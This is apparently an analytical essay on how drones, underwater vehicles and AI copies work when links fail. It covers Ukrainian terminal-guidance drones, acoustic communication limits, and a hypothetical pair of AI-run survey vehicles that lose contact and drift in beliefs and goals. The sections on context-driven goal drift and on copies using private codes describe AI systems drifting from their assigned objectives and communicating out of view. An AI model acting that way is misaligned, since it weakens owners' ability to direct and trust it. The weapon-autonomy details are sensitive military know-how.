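The spool is heavy, however, so the drone carries less explosive and turns less easily. In the woods of Russia's Kursk region, pilots had to fly slowly to keep the cable from catching on trees, and Ukrainian soldiers shot many of the drones down with shotguns. Old cables now cover fields near the front, where they tangle with new ones. In the area around Pokrovsk, they have wrapped around the wheels and axles of vehicles and stopped them.

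The National Guard's choice of cable drones suggests that on-board software could not do the pilot's job reliably and cheaply, since few units would otherwise accept a heavy spool and a cable that snags on trees. A limited supply of suitable software and computers may also have influenced the choice, but cable drones were not easy to produce in quantity either.

### The last 500 metres

Terminal guidance needs the pilot's link for most of the flight and then does without it. NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes a test of the Lupynis-10-TFL-1, a drone made by the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law. The sequence was as follows:

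1. The pilot flew the drone towards the target by radio.
2. He selected the target, an old car that an employee was driving along a dirt road, and a red flash on the monitor told him that the software had locked on.
3. He let go of the control stick.
4. A small computer on the drone kept the car in view and corrected the course until the drone reached it.

The module can take over from the pilot for the last 500 metres. Horowitz, Dumbacher and Kahn also note in *How Ukraine’s Drone Innovation Reversed Russia’s Momentum* that if the link drops after the pilot has chosen a target, the drone carries on towards it.

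That short distance matters because jammers often sit on or beside the target. If the pilot is 10 kilometres from a tank that carries a jammer as powerful as the pilot's transmitter, the drone receives both signals equally strongly halfway to the tank. At 500 metres from the tank, the jamming is about 360 times as strong as the pilot's signal, and at 50 metres about 40,000 times, assuming both weaken with the square of distance. A drone flying at 60 kilometres per hour covers the last 500 metres in 30 seconds, so the software replaces the pilot only for the half-minute when the link is most likely to fail.

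The task is also narrow. A neural network trained on combat footage recognises a few kinds of object, such as tanks and lighter vehicles, and the drone then steers towards the one the pilot picked. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, who runs The Fourth Law, told NPR that this is very different from the AI in data centres and called his drones "just sort of calculators". In a simpler method, the drone locks onto a fixed point and flies there using inertial sensors, which measure the drone's acceleration and rotation. According to the drone maker in Molloy's study, this method works without video or satellite navigation, but only if the target stays still.

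How much terminal guidance improves the hit rate is still unclear. Neither NPR nor Horowitz and colleagues report a test in which pilots attacked similar targets under similar jamming, with and without the module. Azhnyuk says that AI "can make you 10,000 times more effective", but he cannot mean hits per drone, because a pilot who already hits with one drone in ten could improve at most tenfold. The test that NPR watched took place on the maker's own ground, so it confirms that the sequence works but not how often it works through smoke or against a camouflaged vehicle.

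Reports from users and analysts differ on how mature the technology is. According to NPR, dozens of Ukrainian units already use the TFL-1. Molloy, whose research runs to June 2026, calls such drones "immature and unreliable at scale" and says solutions may mature in one to five years. Both could be right, because dozens of units can use a module that is still rare among the hundreds of thousands of drones Ukraine flies each month. The technology may also have improved between June and October.

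### When the drone chooses the target

A person chooses the TFL-1's target, but some drones no longer need a person to do this. On 6 July 2026 a Russian Molniya drone hit a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three people. An analysis of the wreckage found that the drone had picked its own target, according to LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* (2026), an interview with The Fourth Law's communications director.

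According to the same interview's introduction, soldiers of Ukraine's Khartiia brigade said in March that the Bumblebee drone's software picks out a particular target from a database, locks on and guides the drone to it, with or without a pilot and even under jamming. The drone comes from Swift Beat, a company owned by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. The soldiers' account is better evidence than a sales claim because their unit uses the drone, but they may have described their successes more readily than their failures.

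As drones stop depending on radio, defenders have to fool their cameras instead of jamming them. Both armies already use decoys and camouflage against reconnaissance drones. A pilot fooled by a wooden tank can warn the next pilot, but an isolated drone cannot warn the next drone, which will probably make the same mistake if it runs the same software. Copies of a more capable model would share this weakness, although they might examine the tank more critically before attacking.

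### Finding the way without satellites

A drone that flies hundreds of kilometres must track its position, and satellite navigation is easy to jam. One defence is null steering, which cancels the jammers' signals. The antenna arrays that Shaheds use for this often had four to six channels in 2023. Most now have at least 12, and some have 16. An array with 12 channels could in principle cancel signals from 11 jammers in different directions, compared with three to five for the older arrays.

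Another defence is to navigate without satellites. A drone can estimate its position from its airspeed, compass heading and time since launch, none of which depends on a signal that can be jammed. But this estimate does not account for wind. An undetected crosswind of 5 metres per second would push the drone 18 kilometres off course in an hour. It would then miss a chosen building, though it might still hit a large city.

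A drone can correct that error with a camera, by comparing the ground below with satellite or reconnaissance images of the route that the crew loads before the flight. The drone maker told Molloy that a drone with such images can fly fully autonomously. Fog, snow or darkness could presumably make the comparison harder, and the images go out of date.

Beskrestnov, now a presidential adviser, said on 2 December 2026 that one ring of jammers around Kyiv stops Shaheds from finding targets by GPS and another blocks those that Russia controls by radio. UNITED24 Media's *Why Ukraine’s Electronic Warfare Defenses Can’t Stop Autonomous Shahed Drones* quotes him as saying that the Shaheds that still strike the city rely on autonomous guidance and hit it "practically 'at random'". Russian drone attacks on Kyiv that day killed at least nine people and injured 49.

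Beskrestnov was judging from the day's events, not from a count of wreckage, and it was his job to advise on the defences he described. If he is right, jamming no longer keeps these drones out of Kyiv but still makes them inaccurate. An attacker would then find it much harder to hit a particular power station, but the drones would still endanger people in the city.

### Drones that act together

No step in the TFL-1's sequence involves a second drone. Once the link is lost, the drone receives no information about whether another has already destroyed the car, so two drones may attack it while another vehicle escapes. Most autonomous drones in the war seem to have the same limitation. They can finish a task that a person has set, but they do not divide up targets or revise a plan among themselves. The war is therefore good evidence that a machine can operate for a while without a link to its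 operator, but it offers little evidence about teams of capable copies that have lost contact with each other.

Operations with many drones have relied on people for coordination. In December 2024, near the village of Lyptsi, Ukraine carried out its first attack without infantry, using dozens of ground robots and FPV drones. The robots cleared mines and fired machine guns while the drones supported them from the air. Human operators controlled all the robots and drones. Ground robots have particular difficulty keeping the link to their operators, which Molloy calls a continual problem for the dozens of designs that Ukraine has tried.

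Operation Spiderweb looked more like a swarm, but its coordination came mainly from a plan that people had spent a year and a half preparing and from pilots who stayed connected to the drones. The security service brought about 117 drones into Russia and launched them at the same time from several places. By Ukraine's count, they destroyed or damaged 41 aircraft at four bases. A truck on its way to a fifth base caught fire and exploded. AI helped stabilise the drones and aim them at the aircraft, and the operation also used special coordination software.

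In the one report of a real swarm, Molloy writes that Ukraine "reportedly" became the first country to use an autonomous drone swarm in combat, in September 2025. The swarm was believed to coordinate and adapt with minimal human input. The report is second-hand and does not establish whether the drones could still coordinate if jamming cut the links between them. Molloy's overview of drone operations lists swarms among the tasks of brigades, with vulnerable communications as one of their limits. A swarm that shares information by radio has more links to protect than a single drone with one pilot.

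For now, most coordination is between human units, and it is far from perfect. A crew that wants to fly over a neighbouring unit's sector has to arrange it beforehand, or the neighbours may shoot down or jam the drone. One soldier told Molloy that good coordination with friendly units can be half of a drone's chance of survival. His colleagues joke that "the only thing worse than enemy EW [electronic warfare] is friendly EW". When units change places, a crew may lose drones to its own side until it has made arrangements with its new neighbours.

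## Undersea vehicles and acoustic links

Undersea vehicles always have poor links, even without the jamming that cuts off drones over Ukraine, because seawater absorbs radio waves within metres. Their designers have to assume that a vehicle will be on its own for most of its mission, so these vehicles are an example of what machines can do together when good communication is never available.

### Why vehicles use sound

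The salt in seawater makes it conduct electricity. A radio wave drives currents in the water, and these turn the wave's energy into heat. At frequencies well below a gigahertz, the wave's amplitude falls to 37% over a distance of about

$$\delta \approx \frac{250}{\sqrt{f}} \text{ metres},$$

with the frequency $f$ in hertz. That is 2.5 metres at 10 kilohertz, which is why submarines near the surface can receive very low frequency broadcasts. At 10 megahertz it is 8 centimetres, and the signal's power falls by a factor of about 100 billion within a metre. Durrant, Meyers and colleagues (2025), in *Low-cost Multi-agent Fleet for Acoustic Cooperative Localization Research*, put the range of Wi-Fi and radio in seawater at a few centimetres.

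Underwater, light can carry far more data than sound, but only over short distances, and murky water or poor aim can interrupt the link. Sound is the only practical choice for long links, according to *Sea Trial Validation of the ROS-DESERT Middleware with Autonomous Underwater Vehicles* (Cosimo, Costa and colleagues, 2026).

Sound travels through water at about 1,500 metres per second, so a message takes 6.7 seconds to cover 10 kilometres. Light travels two million kilometres in that time, five times the distance to the Moon, so by Sandberg's test two copies 10 kilometres apart under water are farther apart than a copy on Earth and one on the Moon. If each step is one Apertus-70B response, his formula limits a synchronized group to a radius of 4.4 kilometres under water, compared with 880,000 kilometres for signals that travel at the speed of light.

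### What the water does to a signal

Water absorbs sound too, and the loss rises steeply with frequency. By a standard formula, it is about 1.2 dB per kilometre at 10 kilohertz and 34 dB per kilometre at 100 kilohertz. Over 10 kilometres, absorption weakens the lower frequency by 12 dB, a factor of about 15, and the higher by 340 dB, which no transmitter could make up for. Both also weaken as the sound spreads out. Long links therefore have to use low frequencies, where little bandwidth is available. *A Survey on Underwater Acoustic Sensor Networks* (2017) gives less than one kilohertz of usable bandwidth at a range of 1,000 kilometres.

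Sound also reaches the receiver by several paths, because it reflects off the surface and the seabed. If two vehicles are a kilometre apart, halfway down in water 100 metres deep, the echo from the surface travels 5 metres farther than the direct sound and arrives 3.3 milliseconds later. At 5,000 symbols per second, the echo of one symbol overlaps with the direct sound of the symbol sent 17 places later. A 2010 test off Rhode Island used about this rate, and the *Underwater Acoustic Channel Library* (Li, Chitre and colleagues, 2026) includes a recording from it.

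Motion adds a Doppler shift. A sender that moves at speed $v$, at an angle $\theta$ to the direction of the receiver, shifts a frequency $f_0$ by

$$\Delta f = \frac{v}{c} f_0 \cos\theta,$$

where $c$ is the speed of sound. For a vehicle heading towards the receiver at 1.5 metres per second, the shift is a thousandth of the frequency. For radio it would be five billionths. A one-second message then arrives a millisecond short, which is the length of five symbols at the same rate. To correct for this, the underwater glider that Zou and Sun (2025) describe in *An Acoustic Underwater Glider for the Real-Time Transmission of Observation Data* sends two pure tones from which the receiver can work out the shift.

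Ships, waves and bubbles add noise, and the channel keeps changing. Li and colleagues include a test off Hawaii in which reception varied over periods of a few seconds to several tens of seconds. A sender 10 kilometres from the receiver must wait at least 13 seconds to learn how well its message got through, and by then that information may be out of date.

### What fits through the link

Xu, Irigoien and Alouini (2024), in *State-of-the-Art Underwater Vehicles and Technologies Enabling Smart Ocean*, give data rates for acoustic links of up to 100 kilobits per second within a kilometre, about 20 at 1 to 5 kilometres, about 10 at 5 to 100 kilometres, and at most 1 beyond that. Equipment in use is often slower. *Design and Performance Evaluation of SEANet* (2024) lists a commercial modem that reaches 62.5 kilobits per second over 300 metres, and several others that reach between 6 and 15. The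 field-tested units in *An Asynchronous Triggered MAC Protocol for Underwater Acoustic Networks* (2026) send 1,000 bits per second at distances of up to 5.5 kilometres, and the modems in *Is DRL-based MAC Ready for Underwater Acoustic Networks?* (2026) send 100 bits per second. *Mean-Field-Type Game Theory with Rosenblatt Noise* (2025) cites a 3,250-kilometre link from California to Hawaii at 37.5 bits per second.

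The table shows how long these links would take to send the 500-token report (2 kilobytes) and the compressed photograph (620 kilobytes) from the earlier examples, excluding the signal's travel time.

| Link | Travel time | Data rate | Report | Photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 m, fast commercial modem | 0.2 s | 62.5 kbit/s | 0.3 s | 80 s |
| 5.5 km, field-tested unit | 3.7 s | 1 kbit/s | 16 s | 83 min |
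| 10 km, typical rate in the survey by Xu and colleagues | 6.7 s | 10 kbit/s | 1.6 s | 8.3 min |
| 3,250 km, California to Hawaii | 36 min | 37.5 bit/s | 7 min | 37 hours |

At 10 kilometres and 10 kilobits per second, a report takes 8.3 seconds to arrive in full, and most of that is travel time. The photograph uses as much sending time as 310 reports.

Waiting for confirmation slows the link further. Zou and Sun's glider sends one packet, waits for an acknowledgement and sends the packet again if none comes. With packets of $S$ bits, a data rate of $R$ and a one-way delay of $L$, this delivers at most

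$$\frac{S}{S/R + 2L}$$

bits per second. A 200-byte packet at 1,000 bits per second takes 1.6 seconds to send. Over 5 kilometres the sender then waits 6.7 seconds for the answer, so the link delivers 193 bits per second and is idle about 80% of the time. Zou and Sun accept this because the method is simple and loses little data when the channel fluctuates. They report reliable communication over up to 5 kilometres in the South China Sea.

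Modems from different manufacturers also need a common signal format. NATO quotes João Alves, who worked on the problem, as saying that nothing under water was even remotely similar to the way gadgets on land can connect to any Wi-Fi hotspot. *The JANUS underwater communications standard* (Potter, Alves and colleagues, 2014) described a simple and robust acoustic protocol to fill that gap, and NATO adopted it in spring 2017. Borden explains in *Janus* that the protocol uses a form of frequency hopping in which every symbol has its own position in time and frequency. This helps against echoes, because the echo of one symbol arrives when the receiver is already listening on another frequency. It offers little protection against a jammer, since the standard is public. Rands reports in *NATO exercise explores unmanned and underwater connectivity* that a 2019 exercise off Portugal used JANUS to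 connect a range of surface and underwater vessels. Copies of one AI could use a more compact private code among themselves and keep JANUS for contact with everyone else.

### How a vehicle works alone

Engineers program an autonomous underwater vehicle's mission before launch, and the vehicle adjusts to what its sensors detect on the way. GPS signals do not reach it under water, so it estimates its position from its heading and speed, often measuring speed from the Doppler shift of echoes off the seabed. The error in this estimate grows with the distance travelled.

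How fast the position error grows depends heavily on the instruments. *Improving Self-Consistency in Underwater Mapping Through Laser-Based Loop Closure (Extended)* (2023) gives 0.01% of the distance travelled for the best systems, or one metre after 10 kilometres. In *Learning-Based System Identification for DVL-Constrained AUV Localization* (2026), the error was 5 to 10% of the distance, or about 100 metres per hour, though the researchers calculated this from missions of only about 15 minutes. At that rate, a vehicle's estimate of its own position would be off by 500 metres to a kilometre after 10 kilometres, and so would the position of any mine it reported. Another copy could understand the report perfectly and still have to search a large area for the mine.

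A vehicle can correct its position by surfacing for a GPS fix, or by measuring how long sound takes to reach it from a beacon at a known position. Because sound travels much more slowly than radio waves, a timing error of one millisecond shifts the measured distance by only 1.5 metres, compared with 300 kilometres for radio.

The vehicle also needs rules for handling failures. Durrant and colleagues built theirs slightly lighter than water so that it floats up if it loses power or control, though this doesn't help under ice. A human operator can also send it an acoustic command to abort the mission. *Multi-robot coordination for underwater Mothership–Passenger systems* proposes a method for teams of such vehicles, but its lake tests used a cable and Wi-Fi, so they show little about how the team would perform with acoustic links.

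Vehicles send most long reports after they surface. The vehicles that followed ocean sunfish in *Integrated Monitoring of Mola mola Behaviour in Space and Time* used Wi-Fi, mobile networks or satellites at the surface and kept the acoustic modem for sparse messages. Zou and Sun point out that waiting to surface can make data arrive too late for a decision that depends on it.

Messages under water are short and follow strict formats. In the fleet of Durrant and colleagues, each modem can send 30 bytes every four seconds. A status message uses 28 of those bytes for the vehicle's position, orientation, depth and a few status flags. A lead vehicle requests status from the others one at a time, and moves on if it gets no answer within four seconds. The vehicles need to take turns because one may detect no signal while another's message is still on its way. With ten followers, a full round could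 take 40 seconds.

Vehicles can also share some of what they sense if they send only the essentials. *Above and Below*, a 2026 study of robots that map harbours together, found sonar images too large to exchange, even as JPEGs. Sending only compressed outlines of detected objects took 0.95 to 3.38 kilobits per second on average. A fast modem can carry that over a few hundred metres, but the data from the most demanding of the three sites would have overloaded the 1,000-bit-per-second link that reaches 5.5 kilometres.

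### Six gliders in Monterey Bay

*Coordinated Control of an Underwater Glider Fleet*, by Leonard, Paley and colleagues, describes the best-documented success, an August 2006 trial in which ten gliders measured temperature, salinity and currents in an area of 22 by 40 kilometres off California. A glider cruises without a propeller. It changes its buoyancy to sink and rise, and its wings turn part of that motion into forward travel at 0.3 to 0.5 metres per second. In an earlier trial, strong currents had pushed uncoordinated gliders together, so they measured the same water twice.

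This time, software coordinated six of the gliders continuously for 24 days. Each time a glider surfaced, it got a GPS fix and used a satellite telephone to send its data to shore and receive new instructions. The control rules made each glider respond to the position and direction of its neighbours, rather than telling it where to be at each moment. A glider slowed by a current would cut the inside of a curve to catch up, while the one behind it swung wide. The group had no leader and could carry on with fewer members. Scientists on shore sometimes changed the overall pattern, and the gliders rearranged themselves to match.

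The gliders all followed the same rules, much as copies of an AI system share a policy. Their task was easy in one respect, because the ocean changes slowly. Leonard and colleagues assumed that the correlation between two measurements at the same place falls off as $e^{-t/\tau}$, with $\tau$ equal to 2.2 days. A measurement three hours old therefore has a correlation of 0.94 with current conditions, and one a day old has 0.63. The gliders' positions were less reliable, with an underwater error of 10 to 20% of the distance travelled. A glider moving at 0.4 metres per second would be 430 to 860 metres off after three hours, which hardly matters for a map of water temperature across 40 kilometres.

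### Two vehicles off La Spezia

A trial by Cosimo and colleagues on 19 November 2025 shows how badly a direct link between vehicles can still perform. Two vehicles and a buoy worked off the Italian coast in water about 108 metres deep. One vehicle, the follower, sent 100 packets of 64 bytes over eight and a half minutes. The other, the leader, then dived to measure how the speed of sound changed with depth. Sound tends to stay near the depth where it travels slowest, so the leader ordered the follower to that depth. To make sure the order got through, the leader rose close to the surface, then repeated the order every five seconds on its way down. The follower moved and sent another 100 packets.

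At 960 metres, 9 packets arrived before the move and 15 after it. At 1,030 metres, the numbers were 15 and 17. These gains are small enough to be due to chance, and at 265 metres reception fell from 78 packets to 35. Currents carried the vehicles an unknown distance during each test, and the direction the vehicles faced also affected reception, so the trial does not show whether the method works. The software worked, including the exchange of orders.

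Nine packets in eight and a half minutes is about 9 bits per second, less than a quarter of the rate of human speech. The delay was around 1.5 seconds, although sound travels 960 metres in 0.64 seconds. The vehicles were less than a kilometre apart in calm conditions, and no one was deliberately interfering with the link.

### Mines, payloads and targets that move

Clearing mines is a military task that tolerates such links because the mines stay where they are. In a scheme from *Results from the Robocademy ITN* (2019), three vehicles search separate areas in parallel lanes and need no contact until they meet at an agreed place to exchange findings, which is much faster at close range. They then divide the work again. One might go back to examine suspicious objects while the other two take over the remaining search. They also adjust the next meeting to the amount of work left.

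Navies are now buying much larger vehicles. Boeing delivered the first Orca, a test vehicle, to the US Navy in December 2023. Australia is building a fleet of Ghost Sharks, which the US company Anduril developed with Australian defence scientists. According to a government statement in Luck (2026), *Australia advances undersea warfare capabilities*, the fleet costs 1.7 billion Australian dollars and production is speeding up. eNCA's *Australia's new Ghost Shark submarines grow some 'teeth'* (2026) lists three payloads that Australia approved after secret trials: up to 12 sea mines, equipment for special forces, and aerial drones that can form swarms for reconnaissance and attack.

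A Ghost Shark could deliver mines or supplies to places chosen before launch without any contact on the way, and the aerial drones can use radio once they are in the air. Officials also expect it to work with crewed submarines, which would be harder. Arthur (2026), in *Australia unveils secretive Ghost Shark underwater drone payloads*, calls the officials furtive about how they will use it, so navies may know more about such cooperation than they publish.

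There is much less public evidence of vehicles cooperating against an opponent that reacts to them. In November 2018 a NATO research centre used a network of six nodes, including two autonomous vehicles called Groucho and Harpo, to track a target off the Italian coast. *Cooperative Localization and Multitarget Tracking in Agent Networks with the Sum-Product Algorithm* (2021) used the recordings to jointly estimate the positions of the target and the vehicles. The target was NATO's own research ship, the Leonardo, whose crew had no reason to evade the network.

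The figures from La Spezia suggest how hard it would be to follow a submarine. If 9% of packets arrive and the sender transmits one about every five seconds, the first packet gets through after almost a minute on average. In that time, a submarine moving at 10 metres per second covers about 570 metres, while a small vehicle at one metre per second covers 57. The submarine might also hear the messages and change course. Copies trying to intercept it could not chase it by reporting each sighting to each other. They would have to spread out beforehand along its likely routes, and each would have to act on what it heard itself.

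## What a cut-off instance carries with it

Suppose two underwater vehicles, North and South, run copies of the same model and survey the seabed along the route of a planned power cable. They have divided the route into 21 squares. North surveys squares 1 to 10 and South surveys 12 to 21. Whichever finishes first goes on to square 11 and drills a sediment core. Each vehicle can take only one core. At ten in the morning the acoustic link between them fails.

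Until the link returns, North has only the computer in its hull, the orders it received before launch and the contents of its context.

### The model that fits on board

Leading models need far more hardware than a small vehicle can hold. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is a useful example because anyone can download its weights. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the model scored 88.3% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of work at a computer's command line, against 88.0% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Its 2.8 trillion weights occupy 1,400 gigabytes at four bits each. vLLM's *Kimi K3* (2026), a guide to running the model, estimates that it needs 1,680 gigabytes of processor memory and at least eight of NVIDIA's GB300 processors. According to NVIDIA, a server with eight processors of that generation draws 14.5 kilowatts, weighs at least 123 kilograms and needs cooling air between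 10 and 30 degrees.

*Introducing NVIDIA Jetson Thor, the Ultimate Platform for Physical AI* (Maheshwari, 2025) describes a computer for robots with 128 gigabytes of memory and a power limit of 130 watts. At 200 watt-hours per kilogram, running the Thor for a day would take 16 kilograms of batteries, and running the server would take 1.7 tonnes. A ship could carry the server, but a small survey vehicle could not. Guidance modules like those on Ukrainian drones need much less computing power than a Thor provides because they only follow a target.

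Memory also limits speed. To write a token, a model has to read every weight it uses for that token, so the basic limit is

$$\text{tokens per second} = \frac{\text{memory speed}}{\text{size of the weights used per token}}.$$

The Thor's memory delivers 273 gigabytes per second, according to CNX Software's *$3499 NVIDIA Jetson AGX Thor Developer Kit features 2070 TOPS Jetson T5000* (2025). Qwen 3.8 27B, an open model with 27 billion weights, takes up 13.5 gigabytes at four bits per weight. At that size it could write about 20 tokens per second, or a 500-token report in 25 seconds. Kimi K3 uses 104 billion of its weights for each token and would write only five tokens per second, even if it fit in the Thor's memory. Drafting several tokens ahead and checking them together can raise these speeds somewhat.

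How much ability North loses by running the smaller model depends on the test. Willison (2026), in *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*, writes that Qwen's score is only one point below those of two open models with 753 billion and 1.7 trillion weights. In August 2025 the research group Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a single gaming processor matched the best models of 6 to 12 months earlier. It added that the real lag might be longer, because developers are more likely to tune small models for particular benchmarks.

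The gap is wider on work with many steps. *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) gives 87.4% as the best result on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and 28.8% as the best for models with fewer than 10 billion weights. Qwen 3.8 27B is larger than those models and presumably better. But a good general score does not guarantee good performance on long tasks. GLM-5.2, a 753-billion-weight model that Qwen nearly equals on the general index, scored only 13 on SWE-Marathon, a test of very long programming tasks, while Kimi K3 scored 42.

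Small models do well on short jobs. In *Intelligence Per Watt*, a 2025 Stanford-led study, they answered 88.7% of single questions accurately. *AgentFloor* (2026) found them good enough for most short, structured work with software tools. They were worse than the best models at long plans with lasting constraints, though even the best models were unreliable at these. Most of a survey is routine, so North needs careful planning mainly when something goes wrong. While the link is down, it cannot pass the problem to a stronger model.

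More attempts can make up for some of the difference. Suvarna and colleagues gave a model with 9 billion weights 32 tries at each task, and it solved 61.8% of the tasks at least once, about as many as GLM-5.2 solved on the first try. But each try began in a fresh copy of the environment, which North could arrange in a simulation but not on the seabed.

A small model is also worse at recognising which try worked. Another 9-billion-weight model, Qwen3.5-9B, produced at least one working solution for 56% of the tasks, but when it picked its best attempt, the choice worked for only 36%. GLM-5.2, choosing from the same attempts, picked a working one for 44%. Before starting, Qwen3.5-9B overestimated its success rate by 41 percentage points and GLM-5.2 by 15. A cut-off copy has to decide when to give up or surface for help, and an overconfident one will do so too late.

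A fleet of small vehicles may therefore not run copies of its owner's strongest model. That model might run at a base on land while a smaller one runs in the vehicles. The base could also run the smaller model to predict what North will do, but North could not run the larger one to predict what the base will do. Owners of closed models might also refuse to put their best weights in a vehicle that an enemy could capture. They could use open models instead, but these are some months behind the best closed models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the average lag at four months in May 2026, and at six to seven months for cyber skills in October.

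### Orders for when nobody answers

Armies that expect to lose contact with their units also use mission command, which lets each unit choose its means within set limits. A 2012 U.S. Army manual, since replaced, uses the phrase "disciplined initiative within the commander's intent". The Lightning Press' *Mission Command* explains that a unit needs this freedom because a route may become impassable or supplies may run out sooner than planned.

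North's orders could follow the same pattern. The purpose is to find out whether the cable can lie safely along the route. The limits are to stay inside the survey area, keep 100 metres away from a gas pipeline and reach the recovery point by eight in the evening. If silt blinds its camera in square 7, North may switch to sonar, come back later or skip the square, and it can judge each option by how well it serves the purpose.

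Mission command takes practice. The U.S. Army's *TRADOC CG emphasizes the importance of mission command* quotes General Townsend, who then led the Army's training command, as saying that many soldiers found the idea "confusing or insincere". Senior leaders thought that mandatory training had left junior leaders too few chances to lead. An owner of AI copies could make a similar mistake by training them to ask permission before every unusual step and then sending them where nobody can reply. The owner also has to decide in advance how much damage a copy may risk without asking.

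Each of Britain's four missile submarines carries a handwritten letter from the prime minister, telling its commander what to do if a nuclear attack has destroyed the country and killed those in authority. The four letters are identical. Forces News lists the possible instructions: retaliate, do not retaliate, use your own judgement, or put the submarine under American or Australian command if possible. This list may be incomplete, because Britain's defence ministry lacks information on the options, according to tompashby in *Command options for PMs’ apocalypse letters to nuke sub captains not held*. The letters are kept in a safe inside another safe, and officials destroy them unread when the prime minister leaves office, according to The War Zone's *Letters Of Last Resort Are Post-Apocalyptic Orders for UK Vanguard Sub Crews*.

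Each letter covers a single decision and may leave that decision to the commander. Before opening it, the commander has to establish that the government is gone, because a failed radio would also cause silence. North likewise cannot be sure why South is silent. A submarine at sea when the prime minister changes presumably keeps the old letter until it returns, just as a copy keeps its old orders until an update reaches it.

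Four copies with the same information would probably agree more often than four captains told to use their own judgement. They would also tend to read an unclear order the same way. For example, "finishing" ten squares could mean only completing the sonar survey, or processing the data as well. North and South would probably pick the same meaning without discussing it, but if the owner meant the other one, both would be wrong.

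A copy can also reread its orders word for word, as long as they are still in its context. Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Small Open Source AI Models (4B-40B)* gives Qwen 3.8 27B a context limit of 256,000 tokens. At 20 tokens per second, North would reach that limit after about three and a half hours of continuous reasoning. Its software would then have to summarise or delete some of the context. The software could always keep the orders, but North would lose details of what it had seen and why it had made its choices.

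Copies can perform worse as tasks get longer, even though they have no body to tire. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026), GPT-5-mini completed 93% of the shortest tasks that involved acting in a physical setting, but only 7% of the longest. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 96% to 4%. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) tested nine models on a task that varied in length. Eight were perfect or nearly perfect at two steps, but all nine did badly at 16. Qwen2.5-72B succeeded every time at four steps but only about one time in eight at 16. If every step had carried the same risk of failure, a model with that result at 16 steps would have succeeded only about 59% of the time at four. Either the later steps were harder or the model became less reliable as it went on.

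These are older models, and newer ones last longer. OpenAI's score on SWE-Marathon rose from 14 with GPT-5.5 to 39 with GPT-5.6 Sol. The small models that fit in a vehicle may take longer to reach that level.

Exact recall and tireless work do not help when the orders do not cover the situation, and a human crew with the same orders would face the same problem. At two in the afternoon, North finds a layer of soft mud in square 4 that the cable could sink into. A core would show how deep the mud is, but the orders reserve North's only core for square 11 if North gets there first. The orders do not define "first" for vehicles that are out of contact with each other.

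### How equal weights lead to different plans

At three o'clock North finishes its squares. It has been moving against strong currents since noon and has heard nothing from South, so it concludes that South is probably in trouble and heads for square 11. South has had calm water, but its modem has picked up noise all day. It concludes that North is fine but slow, finishes twenty minutes later and also heads for square 11. Each conclusion is reasonable given what that vehicle has seen, and either copy would probably have reached the other's conclusion if it had seen the same things.

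Experiments confirm that context can change a model's beliefs while its weights stay fixed. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, compared a model's answer $y$ to a question $x$ before and after it had accumulated a context $c$, so they measured the change from

$$p(y \mid x) \quad \text{to} \quad p(y \mid x, c).$$

After ten rounds of debate with another model about moral dilemmas and safety, GPT-5's stated beliefs had shifted in 54.7% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4's in 24.9%. These rates are high partly because the researchers chose questions on which models often disagree, and because the other model was trying to win. Nobody argues with North, so its situation is closer to the tests in which six models read political texts or did their own research on the web. Stated beliefs shifted in 7 to 27% of cases after reading and in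 2 to 11% after research.

Reading also changed the models' actions. When Geng and colleagues gave them tasks in which the choice of tool implied a position, 9 to 26% of the choices shifted after reading. In the persuasion tests, stated beliefs changed within the first few rounds, but actions kept shifting as the conversation grew longer. A copy might therefore act differently from its partner even when both give the same answer to a direct question.

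Small shifts add up between two copies. Suppose both would have answered a set of yes-or-no questions the same way, and each then changes each answer with probability $p$, independently of the other. They now disagree on a share $2p(1-p)$ of the questions, which is 18% if $p$ is 10%. Political opinions are easier to shift than depth readings, so the share would probably be lower for most of a survey vehicle's decisions. But whether South is still afloat is a matter of judgement, so the copies' answers to that question may shift more easily.

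Goals can drift as well as beliefs. *Technical Report* (2025) studied agents that had to keep to one goal over more than 100,000 tokens. All of them drifted more when they had to adapt over a long period under pressure to do something else, seemingly in part because they became more likely to continue patterns in their own context. North could write 100,000 tokens in under an hour and a half. If it has skipped three squares because of poor visibility, it might skip a fourth mainly out of habit.

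Newer models resist goal drift better. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), recent agents in a simulated stock market kept to their goal of maximising profit even under pressure. But when they started from the context of a weaker agent that had already drifted, they often continued the drift instead of correcting it.

A version of Shulman's resets could help North without any link. North would write its observations to a file, start a fresh instance with only the original orders and that file, and compare the two plans. If they differ, earlier reasoning has probably influenced the current plan more than the facts justify. The fresh instance would still depend on what the old one chose to write down, and the reset could not bring North's plan closer to South's where North and South have seen different things.

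### Settling accounts after reconnection

At six in the evening the link returns at 1,000 bits per second. Each vehicle now has a core from square 11. Sending a full context of 256,000 tokens would take well over two hours, while a 500-token summary takes 16 seconds. The summary should contain:

1. the version of the weights and orders each vehicle is using, and what its clock reads;
2. the squares it has surveyed, with times and the likely error in its position;
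3. what it has used up, including the core and its battery charge;
4. what it has promised to anyone else and what it intends to do next.

Leaving out most of the reasoning saves time and may also prevent inherited drift like that in the stock-market experiment. If South took over North's full log, it might also pick up North's habit of skipping squares. South can still ask why North skipped a particular square. Raw sonar images can wait until a ship recovers both vehicles.

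Some records are easy to merge. North has surveyed squares 1 to 11, except those it skipped, and South has surveyed 11 to 21. The combined list contains every square on either list, and it is the same whatever order the reports arrive in, even if one arrives twice. Database engineers design many shared records this way so that separated machines can update them independently.

Measurements can conflict, however. Suppose North puts the depth at one point in square 11 at 41 metres, with a typical error of one metre, and South puts it at 43 with an error of two. If their errors are independent, the best combined estimate is

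$$\frac{41/1^2 + 43/2^2}{1/1^2 + 1/2^2} = 41.4 \text{ metres}.$$

Copies often make the same errors, especially when they interpret an unclear sonar image. Averaging two equally good estimates cuts the typical error by 29% if their errors are independent, but by only 5% if the errors have a correlation of 0.8. If two copies are both sure that a shape is a boulder, their agreement is little better evidence than the opinion of one of them.

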